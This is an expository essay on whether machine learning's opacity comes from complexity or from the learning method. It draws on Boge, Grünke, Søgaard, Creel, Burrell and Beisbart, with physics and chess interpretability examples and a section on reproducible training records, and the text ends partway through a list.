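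Boge thinks these cases also show that complexity is not the only source of opacity. Someone can inspect every part of a small neural network and still not know at first what each unit contributes. The example is a good reason to doubt that size explains all opacity, but it concerns what the parts of a finished network do, and knowing how training produced them might not help explain that.

The comparison with instruments also has a limit. The engineers who built the pixel layer knew what a capacitor was for and roughly where each one should be, so the physicists were checking and refining a picture they already had. Researchers who examine a trained network know its architecture but have no comparable plan of what each weight should do. Even if the two kinds of opacity are continuous, as Boge and Grünke say, the network may still be much harder to understand.

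### The paper's history and Grünke's thesis

Boge and Grünke dated their paper 2019 and deposited it in the PhilSci Archive, a philosophy of science repository, in July 2020. It was a preprint of a chapter for *The Science and Art of Simulation II*, which they expected Springer to publish in 2020. A later publication list on Boge's University of Wuppertal page gave 2022 as the expected year. Boge's article of January 2026 still describes the chapter as forthcoming.

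A revised version of the preprint is the fifth chapter of Grünke's thesis, which he defended in October 2022. The preprint attributes method-induced opacity to the machine's quasi-autonomy during training and the invisibility of the training stages in the final network. The revision still claims that nobody can infer those stages from the final network, but its summary of the causes mentions only the quasi-autonomy. That puts more weight on the absence of human guidance, which the example of the straight line shows is not enough by itself to make a model opaque.

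The revision also defines complexity more precisely. A simulation is complex mainly because it has many variables and parameters with many relations between them, and dividing the work among programmers adds to the complexity. The definition does not mention the number of steps in a computation. If a long sequence of simple updates does not count as complex, it is easier to argue that training adds a source of opacity other than complexity. If it does count, as it does in the common complaint that nobody can survey all the steps of a simulation, much of the opacity of training is due to complexity.

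The thesis's sixth chapter, first published as an article in 2019, applies the same ideas to chess. It compares Stockfish, whose programmers worked with strong players to choose the features it uses to evaluate a position, with DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero received only the rules. It started with random parameters and adjusted them over nine hours and 44 million games against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6.

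Grünke does not use AlphaZero as an example of method-induced opacity, although it seems an ideal one. He concludes that its training adds many calculations of the same kind that AlphaZero and Stockfish perform during play, all of them well-defined steps that someone with enough resources could carry out. In his view, the important difference is that people know which features of a position Stockfish evaluates but not which features AlphaZero's network represents.

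Grünke illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When it made an unexpected move in the first game, its programmers traced the move to a bug and fixed it. Grünke thinks AlphaZero's programmers would not know which weights to change in such a case. A complete history of the training would not necessarily be enough, because they would still have to find out what the weights do.

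The two chapters are compatible if the chess chapter is only about how deep the opacity goes. The steps of training and the steps of play are both contingently opaque, even if for different reasons. But the chess chapter can explain why AlphaZero is harder to understand than Stockfish without treating the learning method as a separate source of opacity.

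## Whether the learning method is a separate source of opacity

In a 2022 article, three years after his paper with Grünke, Boge no longer treated training as a separate source of opacity. He used the term how-opacity for not knowing how a network changes the function it computes in response to data. He wrote that how-opacity in effect adds to the opacity that comes from complexity, so it is continuous with the opacity of simulations. He now saw the new problem as what-opacity, which means not knowing what a network has learned from its data.

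Boge cited Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) in support. Burrell remarks that a programmer can implement a learning algorithm so simply that its logic is almost fully comprehensible, but such a program is unlikely to be of much use. Her remark makes it plausible that learning alone doesn't obscure anything, but leaves open whether learning makes a large network more opaque than it would be if someone had set the same weights by hand.

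Boge also doubted that how-opacity does much harm to science. He used the philosopher Emily Sullivan's example of Thomas Schelling's housing model, which shows that even modest preferences for similar neighbours can produce segregated districts. People can learn this from the model without knowing which programming language the modellers used, or even whether they used a computer or moved pieces on a checkerboard. Boge and Grünke, however, had asked for insight into the computation, not into housing. The example suggests that some researchers can do their work despite how-opacity, but it doesn't show where how-opacity comes from.

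In his later retrospective, Boge partly returns to the older view that AI's particular opacity comes from its method, in which people delegate learning to a machine. But several of his examples have little to do with learning. One is that a deep network nests simple structures inside one another until nobody can follow how they work together. Another is that standard software libraries compute many mathematical functions only approximately, usually without showing the user how. Both points would hold for a network whose weights someone had chosen by hand, and approximate library functions can cause the same problem in a climate model. Boge seems to use "method" for any technique whose workings its users don't fully know. Whether learning itself adds opacity is a narrower question, and answering it requires a way to examine one property of a model at a time.

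### Søgaard's test

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen proposed such a test in 2024. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to a certain output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

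To test whether a property of neural networks is sufficient for opacity, Søgaard adds it to a small machine learning model that people already consider transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He doesn't remove the property from a network to see whether the network becomes transparent, because that test fails if opacity has several sources. Similarly, shortening the sentences in a book won't make it easy to read if its topic is also difficult.

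He starts from two kinds of model. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules that a program learns from data. His example labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. This is "exclusive or" again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs. A Naive Bayes classifier stores how common each feature is in each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and boxes make up 90% of the objects labelled 1 but only 50% of those labelled 0. The probability that a new box belongs to class 1 is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. For a cylinder it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. It is easy to see why this model assigns boxes to class 1, and anyone with the training data can recompute its numbers by counting.

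Søgaard applies the test to five properties that other authors have blamed for the opacity of neural networks.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Deciding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No | A Naive Bayes model with a million parameters |
| Continuity: values that vary smoothly | No | No | A small Naive Bayes model, which works with probabilities |
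| Nonlinearity: more than weighted sums | No | No | The tree for coloured boxes and cylinders |
| Instrumentality: parameters without a defined meaning | No | No | A small model with a few hidden variables |
| Incrementality: learning from one small batch after another | No | Yes, if the order can change the result | A network with two parameters |

### Size and the opacity of inference

Suppose a huge Naive Bayes model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For a short review, a person can explain the result by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, more words matter than anyone can hold in short-term memory, and often no small subset of them decides the result. Søgaard expects many machine learning researchers to object that people can still read the parameters one by one. He answers that a person would have to weigh too many of them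 at once.

The same model is not training-opaque. Each parameter is a frequency that someone can recompute from the training data without using the others. This is true however many parameters there are, so their number alone doesn't hide how training produced them.

Søgaard attributes other apparent sources of inference-opacity, including nonlinearity, to size. For example, suppose one rule turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A second rule then multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15. Together they leave x unchanged up to 15, give 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and give 12x + 19 above 30. A long chain of such rules would be hard to follow, but he attributes this to the chain's length rather than its nonlinearity.

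His treatment of instrumentality is less convincing. He compares a hidden unit to mass, a convenient shorthand for volume times density, and notes that a decision tree doesn't become opaque because one of its rules refers to mass. But mass is a concept that people already have and use elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a node has no known meaning. Clustering is a better example because clustering programs sort data into groups that need not match any category people know, and researchers usually still count the simpler programs as transparent. The weakness of the mass comparison matters because instrumentality is the property closest to Boge and Grünke's concern that no physics model underlies a network's weights.

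From these cases, Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. He calls the hypothesis bold and admits that finding no counterexample in the literature doesn't prove it. Boge's claim that the role of single units can be unclear even in a small network looks like a counterexample. The network for "exclusive or" described earlier has one hidden unit that adds the inputs and another that responds only when both are 1. A different network gives the same four answers. One of its hidden units subtracts the second input from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and the output adds the two results after setting negative ones to zero. Each hidden unit therefore responds to one of the two cases in which the answer is 1. Someone who sees only the nine parameters has to work out which design the network uses.

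But they can do so in a few minutes. Boge says only that the role of the units is not clear at first, and Søgaard doesn't specify how long an inspection may take. If an inspection may take an afternoon, this case doesn't refute Søgaard's hypothesis. The hypothesis may also hold for somewhat larger trained networks, but neither of them tries to answer the empirical question of how much larger.

Another objection is that the five properties might cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that not all neural networks have all five, since some use only two-valued parameters, for instance. He also points to online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from data as they arrive. They are instrumental and incremental, but small ones are clearly inference-transparent. This is a good answer for those two properties, but it doesn't cover the combination of size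 and instrumentality, which is what people face in a real network. A person can at least look up a single word in a huge Naive Bayes model and learn which class it favours. The test only determines whether a model is opaque, and size alone is enough to make it so. It therefore can't show how much worse the problem becomes when the individual parameters also have no meaning.

### Learning in small steps

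Incrementality is the decisive property for training-opacity. Søgaard first separates training-opacity from inference-opacity with a thought experiment about two identical networks. One has been trained, while the other has never seen any data but by chance has random starting weights identical to the first network's final weights. Both compute the same outputs in the same way, so they are equally hard to understand. How a network reached its weights therefore makes no difference to its inference-opacity.

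The thought experiment also shows what a rough knowledge of training can explain. If both networks classify collisions well, the second does so by pure luck, but the first network's success can be explained at least in outline, because the updates repeatedly reduced its loss on similar collisions. People know this much about every network trained by stochastic gradient descent, but they usually don't know why training ended at these weights rather than others that would have done equally well.

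Søgaard then claims that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque. Suppose a network with weight w and bias b outputs wx + b, and the loss is half the squared error. Both parameters start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. The two training examples are A, with input 1 and target 1, and B, with input 0 and target 0.

| Order | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|
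| A, then B | w = 0.5, b = 0.5 | w = 0.5, b = 0.25 |
| B, then A | w = 0, b = 0 | w = 0.5, b = 0.5 |

The order changes the bias but not the weight. In a realistic case, each parameter would result from thousands or millions of updates, and someone who didn't know their order often couldn't explain the final values.

The order of the examples doesn't always affect the final result, though. If the program keeps going through the two examples, both orders lead towards w = 1 and b = 0, the line that passes through both points. After 20 passes, both orders bring the parameters within about 0.002 of those values. Someone who knows the two examples can explain the result without knowing their order. Søgaard allows for this by saying that incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity only "in the absence of convergence guarantees". Large networks normally have no such guarantee, because many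 parameter settings fit the data about equally well and the path of training affects which one the network reaches.

A decision tree algorithm called ID5R illustrates the same exception. Like the related algorithms ID4 and ID5, it processes training examples one at a time, revising its tree as it goes. But ID5R always produces the same tree from the same examples, whatever their order, while ID4 and ID5 can produce different trees. Søgaard concludes that ID4 and ID5 lead to training-opacity and ID5R does not. So learning in small steps causes opacity only if the result depends on the path training takes.

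### The method or the missing record?

Søgaard calls the two-parameter network opaque because it was trained on a random sequence of examples that was either never stored or later deleted. That sounds more like poor record-keeping than a property of learning.

Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to people if they don't know some relevant part of it. In the two-parameter case, the order of the examples is relevant because of the learning method and unknown because the record is missing. The order doesn't cause opacity with ID5R, even if people have lost it, because they don't need it. Nor does it cause opacity with ID4 when there is a complete log, because people can then look up the order they need.

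Keeping such a log is easy for a small network, provided someone decides in advance to save it. At four bytes per entry, the order of a million training examples fits into four megabytes. Søgaard writes that the way training produced a network is accessible with the training history but not without it. He contrasts this with an imaginary doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She may now be more inclined to diagnose sleep apnoea in people with bushy eyebrows without being aware of it, and nobody can recover the full sequence of cases that shaped her judgement.

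The two-parameter case shows that opacity about training can arise without a large model, but not that the learning method is sufficient for opacity. It also shows that the information needed to understand training depends on the method. For Naive Bayes the data are enough, while an order-sensitive method also requires the order of the data and the starting values.

A log would let people learn what happened, but it might not give them insight. Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that people can examine the code and the logs after even the fastest run, so speed isn't the real obstacle. But a computation may be so long that checking every step would take more than a lifetime. Even someone who did check every step, like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, might still lack insight.

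Naive Bayes and the two-parameter network differ in how easily a person can summarize their training, even if both learn from a million examples and people have complete records of both. Naive Bayes arrived at a parameter by counting how often a word occurred in positive reviews, and this summary makes almost all the detail irrelevant. The two-parameter network may also have a short description, for example that recent examples count more than old ones. For a large network with several layers, the effect of each update depends on the values that all the earlier updates produced, and no comparably simple summary is available.

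The learning method therefore affects how many details matter, while the length of training and the number of parameters affect whether people can cope with them. This explains part of the disagreement about whether the method is a separate source of opacity. Grünke's thesis leaves the number of steps out of its definition of complexity, so a long training run can look like something other than complexity. Boge's 2022 article counts the learning procedure as part of the algorithm's complexity, which leaves little opacity for a separate source to explain. Boge's later choice seems better for comparing networks with simulations, because in a weather simulation, too, each step depends on all the previous ones and the final state doesn't reveal how the program reached it.

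### Burrell's and Creel's classifications

Burrell divides opacity differently, into three forms. Companies and governments may keep their algorithms secret, people may lack the technical skill to read code, and mathematical optimization over a huge number of dimensions may not match the way humans reason and interpret things. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes this last form as a variant of Humphreys's epistemic opacity.

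Secrecy and lack of skill aren't specific to complexity or learning, but they can produce the same gap as a missing record. If a company refuses to publish its full log of a training run, the run is opaque to outsiders because they lack information, just as it would be to everyone if the company had deleted the log. When the log still exists, publishing it would be enough to fix this.

Burrell's mismatch combines two problems. One is scale, which is a matter of complexity. The other is that an optimizer sets the weights to whatever values reduce the loss, whether or not they represent anything people have a word for. This second problem results from the learning method, but not from ignorance of the training history, because a network that reached the same weights by chance would be just as hard to interpret.

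Creel focuses on opacity that affects knowledgeable users and programmers, setting aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computational system and argues that people can have any one of them without the others.

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
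- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realizes that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Functional opacity cuts across the distinction between complexity and method. Creel's example of a program that may lack functional transparency comes from genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly tries many candidate programs on a task, then swaps and mutates parts of the best ones. The case resembles method-induced opacity because nobody designs the final algorithm, but Creel attributes the difficulty to the algorithms often being complex, long and unintuitive. On this account, the lack of human guidance leads to opacity through complexity. Creel also thinks that handwritten kludges can make a climate model functionally opaque.

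Functional transparency is also ambiguous for machine learning because, as Creel notes, a learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Researchers know the rule for stochastic gradient descent, but they generally don't know the higher-level rules the finished network uses to sort its inputs. Creel therefore concludes that people lack functional transparency about deep networks, though they may have it for the learning rule.

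Structural opacity usually results from size and from the way large programs grow. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field hadn't known about. They knew the mathematics, but the code didn't do quite what they thought. It is relatively easy to find out what a small neural network is actually doing, since a person can trace each unit's response.

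Run opacity can arise without complexity or learning. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. Even someone who knows the algorithm and the code perfectly won't find such an error without information about that particular run.

The order of the examples in a training run also seems to be a matter of run transparency. Søgaard classes both of his kinds of opacity as functional and says he will leave run opacity aside. But in his two-parameter case, everyone can know the learning algorithm and how the code carries it out. They don't know the order of the data in a particular run, which Creel's definition counts as knowledge of the run. If this is right, the simplest case of training-opacity is a gap in run transparency, and good records would close it.

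### Missing higher-level descriptions

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) starts from what working scientists and commentators say about the opacity of machine learning. They complain that they find particular things hard to do, such as accurately predicting a model's outputs. Beisbart treats these complaints like the symptoms of a disease and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis. He concludes that this kind of opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and partly causes the symptoms, but that another cause is the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

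A good description lets people work out how something behaves without following its parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, for example, but its pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict roughly what will happen when someone compresses it. The number of parts therefore doesn't settle whether a good description exists. Using a learning algorithm doesn't settle it either, since a straight line fitted by a computer is still easy to describe.

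On this diagnosis, the learning method has a smaller but still important role, which is to help explain why researchers lack a higher-level description of a trained network. Physicists usually have such a description of a simulation because they needed one to write the code. Researchers can train a network without one, so if they want it, they have to look for it afterwards. This doesn't mean they have to reconstruct the training to find it. They might find it by studying the finished weights, and a complete history of the updates might not contain it in any usable form.

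The following table compares these terms with the distinction between complexity and method.

| Term | Link to complexity | Link to the learning method | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boge's how-opacity | Strong, since it is continuous with the opacity of simulations | It concerns training | In 2022 Boge doesn't treat training as a separate source |
| Søgaard's inference-opacity | Size is enough | None, since the training history makes no difference | It leaves open how much meaningless parameters add to the problem |
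| Søgaard's training-opacity | Size is not enough | Order-sensitive training in small steps | It also depends on whether someone kept a record |
| Burrell's secrecy and lack of skill | None in particular | None in particular | Both concern access and education |
| Burrell's mismatch with human reasoning | Scale | Optimization without regard to human concepts | It combines both and is not about training history |
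| Creel's functional opacity | Kludges in large models | Algorithms that nobody designed | It occurs in hand-written and learned programs |
| Creel's structural opacity | Large and tangled code | Weak | People can often avoid it in small networks |
| Creel's run opacity | Weak | Unknown data order in a training run | It includes hardware faults |
| Beisbart's missing descriptions | Size makes them more necessary | Training doesn't require anyone to have one | Large systems and learned models can both have them |

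Beisbart suggests using "opacity" either as an umbrella term for all the difficulties that researchers have with these models, or for the one specific problem that does most to explain those difficulties. In the broad sense, the learning method is clearly one of the causes, because it can make the order of the data matter and it produces working models that nobody has described. For the narrow sense, the lack of higher-level descriptions seems a better candidate than the learning method. A good description would help someone predict a network's behaviour even if the training history were lost, but they could still find the behaviour hard to predict if all they had was a perfect record of the training.

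## Not knowing what a model has learned

A researcher with a perfect record of a training run may still not know which features of the data the finished network uses. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information in them. Suppose doctors had placed a ruler next to most of the tumours they photographed. The training record would contain every image and every update, but only as pixel values and changes to weights. To find out whether the network responds to tumours or to rulers, the researcher would have to go beyond the record, for example by giving the network a picture of a ruler on healthy skin.

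A model may learn features that people have no word for. Ratti contrasts two ways of preparing brain scans for a psychiatric classifier. Psychiatrists can choose a quantity they understand, such as cortical thickness, and calculate it from each scan. If the program instead constructs its own features, it is hard to tell whether they reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

### What-opacity and model-opacity

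In 2022, Boge used the term "what-opacity" for the problem that people don't know which complex, non-obvious features of the data allow a network to succeed. In an earlier paper, Boge and Grünke had described a further problem, model-opacity, where no known procedure leads from a network's output to a model of the reality behind the data.

An example from particle physics shows the difference. When a particle decays into an electron and a positron, physicists can calculate its invariant mass m from their energies E and momenta p. In units where the speed of light is 1,

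m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

If the electron and positron have 500 GeV each and fly apart in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 1,000 GeV. If they fly off at right angles to each other, m is about 707 GeV, and if they fly in the same direction, it is almost zero. The energies are the same in all three cases, so calculating the mass requires the momenta as well. A network given the energies and momenta may learn to compute something equivalent to m without having any unit that people could easily recognise as "mass".

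A physicist who doesn't realise this faces what-opacity. If she finds out, she still faces model-opacity, because she needs a theory of what the particle is and how it interacts with others, and several theories may predict the same mass. Boge distinguished the two in 2022, remarking that the source of novel data is always unclear until someone has an explanatory model, and that this is not specific to deep learning.

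Boge and Grünke speculate that model-opacity may be fundamental, because even a Laplacean demon that can carry out any algorithm may have no algorithm for finding the right theory. When physicists train a network on simulated collisions, they know what "signal" means because they put the hypothetical particle into the simulation. If the network later flags something unexpected in data from a new collider, nobody has a hypothesis about what it is. Boge and Grünke leave open whether opacity is fundamental, noting that it would be contingent for the philosopher Kyle Stanford's imagined creatures, who can conceive of every serious explanation.

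### Deep networks and calculated masses

The Higgs study that Boge and Grünke used as their example is also Boge's main evidence that networks find features in the data by themselves. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) gave their classifiers 21 low-level features (basic measurements such as momenta), seven high-level features (invariant masses calculated from those measurements), or both. They tested deep networks, shallow networks with a single hidden layer, and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and give extra weight to examples that earlier trees got wrong.

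Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen signal event higher than a randomly chosen background event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Low-level features | High-level features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
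| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The calculated masses helped the trees and the shallow network a lot but added almost nothing to the deep network's score. Baldi and colleagues took this as a sign that the deep network was discovering on its own the insight those masses capture. The number of units doesn't explain the difference, since a shallow network with 10,000 hidden units still scored only 0.790 on the basic measurements.

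The scores show that the deep network extracted about as much useful information as it would have had with the masses supplied, but not that it calculated the masses. Baldi and colleagues trained separate networks to compute the seven high-level features from the 21 measurements, but this shows only that such networks can compute them. The deep network scored just 0.800 when given the masses alone, so the network given the basic measurements must have used information beyond the masses.

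To get some idea of what the deep network had learned, the physicists looked at which events each network accepted when it rejected 90% of the background. The shallow network with the seven masses mostly accepted events whose masses were close to those expected for the signal. The deep network with the basic measurements accepted these events and others whose masses were further from the expected values. The physicists could describe part of what the deep network had learned, but the rest remained what-opaque.

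A second task, involving hypothetical supersymmetric particles, had a different result. Some of these particles escape the detector, so physicists can't reconstruct the masses in the same way. On the basic measurements, the shallow network scored 0.867 and the deep one 0.872, or 0.876 with a training technique that randomly switches off units. Baldi and colleagues concluded that there might be little to gain from building more features by hand. How much a network finds that people have missed evidently depends on the task.

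### Removing a variable from the data

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, looked for the useful features more directly. They simulated a hypothetical particle, the Z′, with a mass of 1,000 GeV that decays into an electron and a positron. The background was electron-positron pairs from photons. They then removed the information in one variable and trained new networks to see how much worse the networks did. They called this "planing", after the way woodworkers smooth a surface.

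Planing gives each event a weight. Suppose 80 of 100 signal events have a mass near 1,000 GeV, but only 10 of 100 background events do. Each signal event near 1,000 GeV gets a weight of 1/80 and each of the others 1/20, while the corresponding weights for background events are 1/10 and 1/90. Each of the four groups now has a total weight of 1, so the mass no longer helps to distinguish signal from background. Chang and colleagues did the same but divided the mass range more finely.

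In the first version of their example, the Z′ interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles (handedness relates a particle's spin to its direction of motion). A deep network had an AUC of 0.989 on the original data but only 0.494 after planing for mass. In the second version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, and even a network without hidden layers still had an AUC of 0.627 after planing for mass. The physicists found a remaining difference in rapidity, which measures how fast a particle moves along the beam. When they planed for mass and the difference in rapidity together, the AUC fell to 0.524 for that network and 0.532 for a deep one.

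However, Chang and colleagues never examined the original networks. They assumed that a sufficiently deep network with enough training uses all the information available, and measured how much information remained without the mass. In the first version, this is good evidence about the original network too. If nothing else separates signal from background, a network that separates them almost perfectly must use the mass or something that varies with it.

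The inference fails when the data contain two features that are each sufficient for the classification. If tumour shape and rulers both identified the cancer images, a new network trained without the ruler information could still do well by using shape. Its high score would not show that the original network had ignored the rulers. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish explaining a model from a broader range of aims, which can include exploring the structure of the data. Planing is better suited to exploring the data than to explaining a model.

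Planing also requires someone to choose the variables. Chang and colleagues knew from theory that mass would matter, and they write that planing is most efficient when combined with physics intuition. They illustrate the difficulty with a network that learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network learned a roughly circular border but had no means of identifying it as a circle.

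### Are the two dimensions independent?

In 2022, Boge used the planing study to argue that what-opacity is independent of how-opacity. By his criterion, two features of a process's opacity are independent if researchers can address them with non-overlapping sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. The planing study used physical variables and overall performance, and did not track how the networks changed during training. A study of the information plane, by contrast, followed the layers during training on artificial patterns of dots, and what the dots stood for did not matter.

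This shows that researchers have different tools, but disjoint variables are not enough for independence. A driver can measure a car's speed by counting the turns of its wheels or by using satellite signals. The two methods need not share any variables, yet they measure the same speed. Boge could reply that his criterion also requires the variables to refer to distinct features. But then someone has to establish that the features are distinct in the relevant way before applying the criterion, which is most of what the criterion was meant to establish.

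Boge also compares opacity to a function of two variables, one of which can change while the other stays fixed. This suggests a better test, which is whether people can have one kind of knowledge without the other. The researcher with the cancer images has a complete record of how the network changed but doesn't know whether it uses the rulers. The opposite also seems possible. *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) examines which function of the data best separates signal from background, regardless of how a machine analyses the data, how people trained it or how many parameters it has. A physicist who can derive that function from theory knows roughly what any near-perfect classifier must compute, even if she knows nothing about its training.

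So neither kind of knowledge guarantees the other, which justifies having two terms. But Boge acknowledged that many studies address both kinds of opacity at once, and that reducing how-opacity can be a first step towards reducing what-opacity. In the cancer example, the researcher could use the record to find which images to inspect for rulers, then train the network again without them.

### Søgaard's objection and Balmer's formula

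Boge claims that what-opacity has no counterpart in simulations or other scientific models. Søgaard doubts that it is unique to deep networks. He points out that people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning methods, such as stacked ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. If what-opacity is unique, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, but Søgaard doesn't try to work out how.

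Boge's argument distinguishes deep networks from simulations better than it distinguishes them from other learning methods. People write a simulation from a conception of its target, so the code already contains the information about why given starting values lead to a given result. Other models that learn from data differ from simulations in the same way. A large set of boosted trees, for example, may also use a combination of measurements that nobody has noticed. Baldi's results suggest that deep networks can extract more of this hidden structure, which would make what-opacity a bigger problem for them, but not one unique to them.

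Boge and Grünke themselves deny that model-opacity is new. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = B × n² / (n² − 4)

With B at about 364.5 nanometres, n = 3 gives 656 nanometres, a red line in the spectrum, and n = 4 gives 486 nanometres, a blue-green one. Balmer could not explain why the formula worked. The explanation came later, with the early quantum theory of Niels Bohr and others, and Boge and Grünke think finding it took ingenuity as well as the ability to calculate. They regard model-opacity as closely related to what Stanford calls the problem of unconceived alternatives, the possibility that the right theory is one nobody has thought of yet.

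The comparison holds for model-opacity but not for what-opacity. Anyone could see from Balmer's formula that the wavelengths depended on whole numbers, and a later theory could try to explain that. A network might predict the same wavelengths from thousands of weights without making the pattern visible. Boge and Grünke also note that people can ask a human scientist, but not a machine, which intuitions led to a discovery.

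### Can researchers name what a network has learned?

In 2022 Boge warned that a network might make a discovery that scientists lacked the concepts to understand. He thought this most likely when researchers are exploring without much guidance from theory, the network has learned without labels, the discovery is unexpected, and understanding it requires a radical change of concepts. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) develops the idea. Functional concept proxies are structures in a network that sometimes give it abilities like those that concepts give people. The title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. In Boge's version, the network has picked up a real feature of the data that researchers don't recognise.

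Earlier reviews gave some support to this worry. Raez (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, found evidence that networks can represent relations between concepts, but thought people's ability to identify those concepts was severely limited. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that many methods for interpreting networks assume more about what networks represent than anyone has established. A label that seems to fit a unit may therefore be wrong.

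Researchers have since become better at extracting features. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, applied it to a model trained on DNA sequences. They found features that matched the coding and non-coding parts of genes, as well as viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Nobody had labelled these for the model, so the result shows that researchers can sometimes reduce what-opacity after training. But they recognised the features by comparing them with what biologists had already described, which doesn't help with a feature that nobody has a concept for.

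A study of AlphaZero, the chess program in Grünke's thesis, is closer to the case that worries Boge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025) searched the network's internal activity for concepts that were largely absent from human games. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples, then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind.

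Four people is a small sample, and the selection left out concepts that were too hard to teach. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from the network that had no established name, so people need not have a word for a concept to learn it. Boge's worry remains more serious for physics. The grandmasters could check their moves against a program known to play better than they do, but physicists with an unexplained signal would have nothing comparable to check against, and they would want to know what caused the signal as well as how to recognise it.

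## What a complete training record shows

Boge and Grünke's demon could recompute a training run if it knew the inputs and the initial weights and biases. Replaying a real run requires more information than that.

| Item | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Code, including the versions of all libraries | The update rule and how the program carries it out |
| Settings, such as the step size and batch size | The size of each update and the number of examples behind it |
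| Initial weights | The starting point |
| Training data, after all cleaning and filtering | The examples that the program can draw on |
| Data order | The examples that each update uses |
| Random seeds | Other random choices, such as which units to switch off temporarily |
| Order of the arithmetic | The rounding errors |

The record doesn't have to contain the updates, because these items determine them. But saving some checkpoints helps, because people can then look at a late step without rerunning training from the beginning.

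*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay any step. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, so one copy of its weights is about 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. In a run of 100,000 updates, saving a copy after every update would take about 640 terabytes. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, which would reduce this to about 6.4 terabytes. Someone who wants the weights after step 12,345 can load the checkpoint from step 12,300 and compute the next 45 updates. Many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients, which their checkpoints must then include.

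Large runs divide each batch among many processors, and with ordinary software, changing the number of processors changes the order of the data. Gensyn avoided this by fixing the order before dividing the data. Random number generators with known seeds choose which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document, and shuffle the documents within each source. The program joins the documents into one stream, cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then assigns the windows to processors. Window 13 goes to processor 1 if there are four processors and to processor 5 if there are eight, but it contains the same text and contributes to the same update in both cases.

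### Why the same code and seeds can give different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

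A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that in some programs each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can differ between two runs on the same machine. Developers can prevent this by giving each group of threads its own subtotal and then adding the subtotals in a fixed order.

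Even a program that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on another. Donaghy and colleagues call the first property determinism and the second, stronger one reproducibility. They list several causes besides the order of addition:

- Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. With three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 the first way and 0 the second.
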